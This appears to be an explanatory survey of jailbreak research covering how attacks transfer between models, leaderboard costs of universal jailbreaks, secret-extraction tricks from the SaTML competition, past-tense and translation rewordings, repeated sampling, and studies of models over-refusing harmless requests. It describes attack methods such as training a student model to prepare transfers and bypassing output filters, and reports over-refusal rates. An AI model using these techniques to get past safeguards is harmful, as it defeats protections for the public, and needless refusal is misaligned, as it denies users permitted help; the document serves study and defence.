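They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. They tested these on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, all from 2024 and ranging from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each input ten times, for a total of more than two million answers. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how useful and harmful it was. They used the average of the ten scores to measure the jailbreak's strength on that model, and the highest to decide whether it had succeeded, with 0.5 as the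 threshold.

They also measured how alike the models were inside. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal state about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt they found the 100 other prompts with the closest internal states. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of all such pairs of neighbours in two models, then

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|.

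Two models score high if they treat the same prompts as alike.

Finally, Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another, using a standard measure called the AUROC. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first model than a randomly chosen jailbreak that failed on the second. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the first model does not help predict success on the second, and a value of 1 means that it predicts success perfectly.

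Across the 380 pairs of models, prediction was never poor when the two models were very similar. It was also good for some dissimilar pairs, so other factors must matter too. The relationship between similarity and prediction was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A high AUROC means that the strong attacks are the ones that transfer, but most attacks may still fail to transfer. The threshold for success was also generous, since one bad answer in ten was enough.

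Correlation doesn't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues made models more similar and measured transfer again. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the student, to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks. The training made the two models more similar internally, and jailbreaks developed on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated.

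An attacker could use the same trick to prepare for a closed model, because it requires only ordinary answers to ordinary questions. But the experiment used only open models, so it is unknown how well the trick works on a commercial system with filters.

### Attacks on text and attacks on internal states

Gupta and colleagues explain why some attacks hardly transfer. They distinguish attacks on the input, such as changes to the text, from attacks on the model's internal representation, the lists of numbers it converts the text into.

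Their proof uses two networks that give identical outputs but represent their inputs differently. The first turns an input x into a list φ(x) of H numbers and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q cancels out, so the two outputs agree for every x. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both outputs.

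Now suppose that an attacker adds a disturbance δ directly to the internal representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), and in general these are different. If Q is a random rotation and δ was the best attack on the first network, the effect on the second is as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one. Its average size, compared with the effect on the first network, is about

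√(2 / πH).

With H = 4,096, a common size for a model of about 8 billion parameters, that is 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. They replaced the words of an attack with 80 lists of numbers fed straight into the model, and optimised these to make it comply with harmful requests. The optimised lists often worked on the model they had attacked, but almost never on others with representations of the same length. They also optimised a text suffix on two models that accept pictures as well as text. Its success rate on 14 other such models ranged from 0% to 100% of requests, and tended to be highest where the underlying language model came from the same family.

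This may explain why two earlier teams found that pictures optimised to jailbreak one model did not work on another, although text jailbreaks often did. In some models that accept pictures, an adapter converts the picture into internal numbers for the language model, so altering the picture is much like disturbing the representation directly. Gupta and colleagues did get picture attacks to transfer, but only between models whose representations were closely aligned.

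The two papers use similarity in different senses. Angell and colleagues' measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours in a model's internal space, so rotating that space leaves the measure unchanged. Gupta and colleagues show that such a rotation is enough to make an attack on representations fail. Two models could therefore get a perfect similarity score and share their weaknesses to text attacks, while an attack on the internal states of one had no effect on the other. The text result matters more for the public because every chatbot user can send text.

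Jailbreaks can transfer between successive versions of one company's model. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a public jailbreak made for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers got past the model's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area of harm it tested. Timm and colleagues' assumption that companies block well-known jailbreaks word for word does not hold for every company.

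### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI launched its leaderboard on 29 July 2026 with a test of four leading models. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks, and one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500 by hand. Both sets covered the 23 ways of carrying the request roughly equally. Every model received the same 1,500 attacks.

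The 360 requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests asked for specific technical content that experts had reviewed to check that it had little legitimate use, and half were simpler requests with an obvious harmful aim. The jailbreaks made a large difference. When Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

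Running 1,500 attacks on 360 requests and four models would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in three rounds. In each domain, an attack passed the first round if it worked on at least four of eight requests, and the second if it worked on at least half of 24 new ones. The third round used all 72 requests in the domain, and an attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. The first round drops few good attacks by chance, because an attack that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests.

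An attack needed to reach 75% in only one domain to enter the totals.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Combinations that were universal across requests on one model were not necessarily universal on another. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 77% were universal on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were on the other two models. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also resisted them. Newer versions were not always safer. In biology, the expert found ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

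The expert's advantage came mostly from choosing better parts. The share of universal combinations rose from 6.3% with random choice to 77% on Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46.2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But the random and expert sets exposed largely the same weak points, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their average success rates across the ten pairings of these two models with a domain. The expert had not adjusted the combinations to any of the four models, so tuning would probably have found more.

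### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 in the table are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker tries combinations one at a time, screens each on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. The estimate also adjusts for successful combinations that are near-copies of one another. Outside biology, the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak for a chosen domain was between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the screening, it would be several times higher.

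FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), makes the result sound worse than the technical report does. It states that an attack costing $58 drew out harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology with either set of attacks. The announcement also gives a price of $24 for Grok's cyber domain, where the one-at-a-time estimate is $206. All of these prices are low, and the models' ranking was the same under every method and setting Timm and colleagues used.

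The announcement estimates that finding a working combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,000. This minimum comes from the size of the test. If a search of 1,000 random combinations finds nothing, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would have worked, and finding one at that rate would cost roughly $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same minimum in biology, where the random search also found nothing. The figure therefore cannot show whether Claude is stronger than GPT, or by how much either exceeds the minimum. It also applies only to an attacker who searches this collection of parts at random.

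In biology, all four companies blocked 81% to 100% of direct requests before the model saw them, depending on the model and the type of request. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked at most 3% in the other domains, and universal jailbreaks worked on it there. This suggests that filters in front of the model help, but they can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol blocked few requests about chemical weapons or explosives at that stage and still resisted universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of work on several layers. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen inputs and outputs, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent a layered defence that July.

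### What the leaderboard leaves out

The test excluded every attack that searches against the live target, such as GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a 2026 method that needs no access to the model's weights. The building blocks, their combinations and the follow-up messages were all fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues say that a separate search for each of so many attacks and requests would be too expensive. They acknowledge that searching attacks can be especially effective on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

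This matters most for the two zeros. They are good evidence that a person who assembles a jailbreak from public parts will probably fail on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are not evidence about tuned attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' study, PIGuard stopped every fixed injection but let most of the tuned ones through. Timm and colleagues call their criterion a minimal standard and say that passing it does not make a model secure.

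The judge probably undercounted successful attacks. An attack counted as a success only if three automated checks agreed that the answer complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content. In a comparison with human labels on 600 answers, the checks wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

Neither the checks nor the human labellers established whether the answers were correct, so the test measures willingness to help more directly than it measures danger. Earlier research found that jailbroken models give poorer answers, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable.

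Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by a security company, has November 2026 results for newer models from Google and OpenAI. It gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. This was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's numbers because they don't show whether any template is a universal jailbreak. A rate of 5.7% could come from one universal jailbreak that almost always works and many templates that never do, or from many templates that each work occasionally.

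### A competition in which attackers used both

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at a machine-learning security conference that shows how people combine universal and tuned attacks when they can choose. Teams first built defences to stop a model from revealing a six-character secret in its system prompt. Each defence could include instructions to the model, and a short program and a second language model to edit its output. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 70B, both long since replaced. The organisers accepted 44 defences, after rejecting those that made the model useless for ordinary questions.

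Then the teams attacked one another's defences. They could practise without limit on versions with random secrets before trying for the real secret, where each attempt affected their score. Over 137,063 chats, they extracted the secret of each of the 44 defences at least once.

Two of the three winning teams started with a common exploit. One team's version told the model to be very brief, opened with some innocent questions, and then asked for the secret as a list of separate characters. It worked unchanged on many defences. Where it failed, the team looked at what had gone wrong and changed the exploit.

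Several defences, for example, planted false secrets. Attackers noticed that the same wrong answer kept coming back and told the model to ignore it. Other defences swapped capital and small letters, which made the answer wrong. Attackers got around this by asking the model to describe each character, including whether it was a capital, because the program that swapped the letters did not change the description. Neither workaround was useful until an attacker knew what the defence did.

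Before they had any feedback, many teams also assumed that their rivals had built defences like their own, and they were usually right. A universal attack designed by someone who has just built a defence is therefore already partly tuned to that type of defence, though not necessarily to each individual one.

Attackers obtained a secret in only 4% of the chats, but teams eventually succeeded in 610 (51%) of the 1,186 cases where a team attacked a particular defence. Persistence and revision explain much of the difference, though teams could also choose defences that looked easy. Attackers sent four or more messages in 15% of the successful chats and about 6% of the others.

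Debenedetti and colleagues do not report how many defences the common exploits broke without any changes, so it is unclear how much tuning added. The winners found it worthwhile to try the low-effort general attack first and to tune attacks only for the defences that survived it.

### Revision on recent commercial models

Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a security vendor's test of 15 closed models, compares single-message attacks with attacks that develop over a conversation. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and conversational attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. A model that resists almost all single-message attacks can still be noticeably vulnerable over a conversation. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4.

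The rate rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, but it fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models. An attack that adapts to its target is not necessarily stronger than a fixed one, because it may be a weaker attack to begin with. A tester who uses only one kind of attack can rank the models in the wrong order.

### How long it takes an expert

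On a well-defended system, an expert creates a universal attack by tuning a template, revising it until it works across a range of requests. The time this takes is another measure of how strong the defence is.

*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about universal jailbreaks, gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The testers broke every system they tried, but the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

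More capable models were not much harder to break. Scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. The leaderboard is consistent with this account, since its four models were all among the most capable at the time and hundreds of templates broke two of them.

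Seven hours of expert work would cost as much as FAR.AI's $14,000 only at $2,000 an hour. The two tests covered different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if an expert could find a universal jailbreak for the strongest models of July 2026 in about the same time, hiring one would be cheaper than searching FAR.AI's parts at random. It may well take longer, because both companies have kept improving their defences.

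### Ten defences, two attackers

An invented example shows the difference in effort. Ten schools each run a maths tutor that may give hints but not solutions, and each tutor has its own defence. One attacker spends 100 messages developing a template, then sends it once to every tutor and breaks four. A second attacker spends 60 messages tuning an attack to each tutor and breaks nine, including the same four. A third attacker follows the winners of the SaTML competition by trying the template first, then spending 60 messages on each of the six tutors it did not break.

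| Approach | Messages | Tutors broken | Messages per break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 110 | 4 | 27.5 |
| Tuning only | 600 | 9 | 66.7 |
| Template, then tuning | 470 | 9 | 52.2 |

The template needs the fewest messages per break but has the worst coverage. Its advantage grows with the number of targets. With 100 tutors of the same mix, the template would use 200 messages and break 40 tutors, or five messages per break, while tuning would still need 66.7. Someone who wants solutions from any tutor will use the template. So will a regulator or customer who wants to compare 100 products, since every product faces the same inputs and repeating the test takes few messages. However, the comparison is unfair if a developer has already trained its product on the same public tricks, because that product will look more robust than it is.

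The average is no use to someone who wants to break one particular school's tutor, or to that school when it wants to know whether its own defence works. If the copied template breaks the tutor, the defence has failed, but surviving the template is weak evidence that a defence works. Six of the ten tutors survived it, and five of those six then fell to an attacker who took 60 messages to study them. The remaining tutor survived both attacks, which shows that it can withstand that attacker for 60 messages.

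## How rewording a request changes whether a model refuses

The attacks described so far add something to a request, such as a suffix, a role to play or a claim of authority. Sometimes rewording the request is enough to avoid a refusal. Rewording can also make a model refuse a harmless request.

People use "rewording" for three different changes. The maths tutor that may give hints but no solutions shows how they differ.

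| What changes | What the pupil writes | Would a full answer contain the solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Solve 3x + 5 = 20. | Yes |
| Surface form | Résous 3x + 5 = 20. | Yes |
| Framing | How did last year's class solve 3x + 5 = 20? | Yes |
| The request itself | Why can we subtract the same number from both sides? | No |

Rewording can change a request's surface form, its framing or what it asks for. A change in surface form alters the wording, language or format but keeps the meaning. A change in framing puts the same content at a distance, for example in the past or in a story. A change in what is requested may keep the same topic, but the user gets something else. For example, if a tutoring model refuses to solve a student's equation but explains the relevant rule when asked, it has done its job and has not been jailbroken. Changes in framing are harder to classify, because if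 the student asks how last year's class solved the equation, the model could give the worked solution or a general remark about the method.

### The past tense in 2024

The best-known study of framing, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), tested models that companies have since replaced. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one 20 times as a question about the past. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one of the 20 replies unsafe. They then repeated the experiment with questions about the future.

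| Model | Direct request | Past tense, any of 20 | Future tense, any of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

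Rewording in the past tense worked on more than half of the requests for every model except Llama 3 8B. R2D2 was the most vulnerable, although its developers had trained it to withstand the gradient attack GCG. On GPT-4o, GCG suffixes that another team had computed on an older model succeeded with 1% of requests, while the past tense succeeded with 65%, both judged by Llama 3 70B. Resistance to GCG did not carry over to a change of tense, which any user might make by accident.

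The size of the effect depended on the judge. GPT-4o's figure fell from 88% to 73% under a rule-based judge and to 65% under Llama 3 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 53% to 25% under Llama 3 70B. For most models, the increase over direct requests was large under all three judges.

The attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think requests in the second group contain words that alone trigger a refusal in any tense. The attack also worked less well when the request was for something very specific, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, which makes sense because the natural answer to a question about what people did in the past is an account of it, not a poem.

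The two o1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, complied about as often as the others but tended to reveal less. For example, they might respond to a request about an article with general advice on writing one. OpenAI had also put a filter in front of the o1 models, which blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

On every model, harmful requests reworded as questions about the future avoided refusal less often than those reworded as questions about the past. This may be because the training data contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because the models treated questions about history as harmless.

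These figures are weak evidence about the commercial models of late 2026, because putting a request in the past tense is now a known attack. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about crimes in the United States, includes it among its standard jailbreaks. In one example from *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a past-tense question still drew a harmful answer from a diffusion language model, a newer design that refines many parts of a reply at once instead of writing it token by token. A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

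### Asking differently and asking again

An attacker who sends 20 rewrites has changed the wording and has also had 20 tries. Repetition alone can do a lot. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 1%, this comes to about 60% after 90 attempts.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeating a request without rewording it. They sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, at an ordinary level of randomness. Another model used a written rubric to judge whether each reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. None of the requests succeeded when sent once, but half succeeded within 100 tries.

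The 50% figure is probably somewhat too high. Some of the hundred replies were incoherent or off topic, and nobody had checked this judge's accuracy against human labels. Picking the most harmful-looking reply out of a hundred also gives a judge many chances to make a mistake.

In the past-tense study, GPT-4o complied with 57% of requests after a single rewrite, compared with 1% of direct requests. The change of framing therefore accounted for most of the rise to 88% after 20 attempts. The other 31 points came from further attempts, each with a new rewrite, so the figures can't separate the effect of new wording from the effect of trying again. If every request had been equally easy, 20 attempts with a 57% success rate would have succeeded on almost all of them, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

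Nguyen and colleagues also compared eight attacks on three small models. The most recent model, Qwen3-8B from 2025, gave no harmful answers to the direct requests. A science-fiction template, sent once per request, succeeded on 50% of the same requests. The template asks for a story with several characters, so it changes both the framing and part of what the user wants.

Translation, which changes only the surface form, never worked on Qwen3-8B. The attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, translated the replies back into English and kept the best of the four. Across the three models, it succeeded on 2.7% of requests when scored with the rubric, but on 96.0% when scored with a cruder judge that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 selected replies from one model and found that 31 just translated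 the request back into English, apparently because the model treated the request as a translation task.

### Training a model to refuse the past tense

A developer who knows about a framing can train against it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, and tested the fine-tuned model on the other 50 requests. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything, and measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

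| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR, any of 20 | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The attack stopped working once refusals made up 5% of the data, but the model then refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The 2% mixture was a better compromise. With it, the model was slightly more resistant than Llama 3 8B, on which the attack succeeded 27% of the time, and much less likely to refuse harmless requests, which Llama refused 19% of the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off further.

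The test shows that a developer can fix this weakness after finding it, but not whether the fix would help with a new framing, because the model was trained and tested on the same framing.

Defences can still make models refuse harmless requests. In *Beyond the Prompt*, adding a defence called ReFuse to three models made them refuse some additional prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe. Refusals rose on all three models for questions about historical events and the privacy of public figures, among other categories. One possible reason is that the defence treats discussion of past wrongdoing as a warning sign, in which case it will also block some history students' questions.

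### The same request in five forms

The past-tense study set out to find a framing that worked. To find out what ordinary variation in wording does, a researcher has to choose the wordings without regard to whether they succeed. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, did this in August 2026 with 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. They put each request in five forms:

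- the canonical prompt, which is the benchmark's own English wording
- a paraphrase, produced by machine translation into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back
- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question, written by a language model.

The indirect question is more a change of framing than of surface form. Every model received the same text, whereas in some earlier studies the target model had to do the translation itself, so its translation skill affected the result as well as its willingness to comply.

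The study tested five models that were no longer current when it came out: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. All ran at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply contained usable harmful content, and its verdicts closely matched a human reader's on a sample of 185 replies.

No form was the most dangerous on every model. Zhou and colleagues compared the four rewordings with the canonical prompt on all five models. Only six of these 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of the six the rewording made the model safer. DeepSeek-V3 complied with 18.9% of the canonical prompts but only 6.8% of the indirect questions, and mixing Chinese into English lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance rate from 14.9% to 6.5%. Translation into Chinese produced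 the one significant increase, raising GPT-4o mini's rate from 7.6% to 13.5%. The tests could have missed smaller effects, because few responses switched between safe and unsafe in any one comparison.

Counting a request as unsafe if the model complied with any of its five forms changes the results. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Unsafe in canonical form | Unsafe in the worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form | Safe in canonical form, unsafe in another | Harmless prompts answered in canonical form, refused in another |
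|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

A model can comply with the same share of requests in two forms, but with different requests in each. Suppose that out of ten requests, a model complies with numbers 1 and 2 in English and numbers 3 and 4 in Chinese. Its compliance rate is 20% in each language, but a user who tries both gets four answers. On average, testing one of the five forms found 53% of the requests that were unsafe in at least one form, and testing three found 85%.

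Sending a request in five forms also gives a model five chances to produce an unsafe reply, so Zhou and colleagues checked how much of the increase came from repetition alone. They sent each canonical prompt five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Nearly all of DeepSeek's repeated replies differed in their exact words, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe on either model. The extra unsafe requests on those two models therefore came from the changes in form. They did not run this check on the other three models.

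The check holds only at temperature 0. Llama 2's results under repetition suggest that at everyday settings the effects of rewording and repetition would add up, so someone who varied the wording and kept trying would find more failures to refuse than either table column shows.

Some rewordings accidentally changed the intent of the request. According to the judge, the paraphrases and the two Chinese forms preserved the intent in 92–94% of cases, but the indirect questions in only 82%. Some of the indirect questions had become abstract, which partly explains why they seemed so safe. Excluding the rewordings that lost the original intent made little difference to the main result. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that were unsafe in at least one form fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

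On GPT-4o, a single past-tense question succeeded with 57% of requests in 2024, while an indirect question succeeded with 6.2% in the newer study. Hypothetical questions may be less effective than questions about the past, as the future-tense results suggest. The newer study also required usable detail for a success and judged replies cut off after 256 tokens. OpenAI may also have improved GPT-4o in the meantime. Neither study tested the past-tense questions with the newer procedure, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

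Rewording also led models to refuse harmless prompts. Models answered between 6% and 18% of the XSTest prompts in canonical form but refused them in another form. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this happened more often than the opposite change, from refusal to answer, did on harmful requests. The harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics, so their rates are only roughly comparable. The check for repetition also did not include the harmless prompts. Still, the results look more like general instability than a weakness that only helps attackers.

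### Benchmarks on which paraphrasing changed little

Two studies of how models make decisions found little or no effect from paraphrasing. In *MANAGERBENCH*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) had models act as a manager choosing between an option that meets a business goal but harms people and a safe option that does worse for the business. A control set replaces the people with cheap, replaceable objects, such as furniture, to test whether a model is so cautious that it gives up the business goal to protect them.

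When GPT-4o paraphrased the business goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the safe option about 5 percentage points more often than before. Scores for the other three models tested, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, moved by about one point or less. Adding a sentence that stressed the goal's importance had a much larger effect, lowering some models' safety scores by ten points or more. That sentence changes what the model has been told to prioritise, so it is not a paraphrase.

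Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, tested newer models more carefully. In their benchmark, ProtectionBench, a model reads about an everyday scene, such as a dog standing in shallow water next to a dropped e-book reader, and says which it would deal with first. Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased all 285 prompts. Two other models checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning and made a real change to the wording, and 262 passed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Jev 1.13 then answered each one four times.

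None of the four models showed a statistically reliable change, either in how often it put the person or animal first or in the share of prompts where it did so at least once. Jev's margin of error, though, was wide enough to include a fall of 22 points or a rise of nearly 10. Li, Chen and colleagues note that their result covers only these paraphrases and doesn't show that rewording never matters.

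These findings are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. Both benchmarks record which of two options the model chooses, and a paraphrase could leave that choice unchanged but still affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. The results are also averages, which moved little in the five-form study too. The model's choices may have changed in opposite directions on different scenes and cancelled out in the average. To rule this out, the researchers would have to report how many choices changed under paraphrase and how many change when the model answers the same prompt again.

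### Asking for something else

The largest effect of rewriting comes from a study of persuasion. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, collected harmless and controversial prompts that current models sometimes refuse, using six models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of these prompts asked for something the user could use, such as a procedure, a script or a message to send. Jordan took 265 pairs of such a prompt and a model that had refused it at least once, and obtained a rewrite for each pair that asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. Each model received each of its rewrites four times, in fresh conversations, and answered all four times in 263 of the 265 cases.

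Chance can't account for this result. Each original prompt had drawn at least one refusal and at least one answer, so some would have drawn four answers in a row on a second test without rewording. Jordan calculated that this would happen in about 29 of the 265 cases. The two judge models sometimes disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal, but 257 rewrites were always answered even when every disagreement was counted as a refusal.

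A paraphrase of a request for a fake sick note would still ask for the note. A question about why employers want sick notes is on the same topic, but answering it doesn't provide a fake note, so a model that refuses the request and answers the question is distinguishing between them correctly. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that rewording defeats 99% of refusals.

When a program rewrites harmful requests to test a model, it may turn a request for a product into a request for an explanation. If the judge counts every answer as a success, it will mistake an answer to the altered request for a jailbreak. Comparing the answer with the original request avoids most of this error, provided that the judge counts only answers that supply what was originally requested.

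The experiment doesn't show how much the new wording contributed by itself. Jordan would need to reword the same prompts while still asking for the usable product, and that test has not been run. The rewrites also covered no plainly harmful requests. Many of the original refusals were probably over-refusals, and users who meet one may be able to get at least part of what they need by asking for an explanation instead.

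### How wording makes models refuse harmless requests

A user may mention a person's race or religion, or explain their own job, to get a better answer, but either detail can make the model refuse.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to label texts as a particular kind of person would, for example a Muslim or a physically disabled person. They used 15 such personas, nine versions of each prompt and three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. All the requests were harmless, so every refusal was an over-refusal.

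The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and the version of the prompt. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time and Qwen 2.5 32B never did. Personas had a clear effect on some models, such as Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused 17.27% of the offensiveness prompts that named a persona and none of those that didn't. Across the models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.67% for prompts naming a Black person and 4.24% for those naming an able-bodied person.

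Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less, and the smaller Llama 3.2 and the Qwen 2.5 models almost never refused. Gemma's refusals increased, from rare in the first version to 13.18% of the offensiveness prompts in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. All 16 models are from 2024 or earlier, so the study documents a trend but does not show how current models in these families behave.

The low ranking of prompt versions in this study suggests that they have a small average effect on refusals, which the decision benchmarks did not count. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of phrasing, because the nine versions combined three phrasings with three rules about the answer. Those rules changed what the model was asked to produce, for example by requiring a label and nothing else, and they greatly affected some models' refusal rates. Llama 3 8B refused 54.64% of the offensiveness prompts when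 it was free to explain its answer, more than twice its overall rate of 23.45%.

The second cause of over-refusal affects professionals. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, studied small models that a court or law firm might run on its own computers to keep case files private. They put a short introduction before each of 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime. One version introduced the user as a defence lawyer, and another as a legal adviser at a national supreme court.

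Introducing the user as a defence lawyer or an adviser to the supreme court made refusals 2 to 20 times more common on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B. The adviser introduction generally led to more refusals than the lawyer one. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite statement of the user's job than after an open instruction to ignore their restrictions. Qwen 3 8B refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without an introduction, and the legal introductions made no significant difference.

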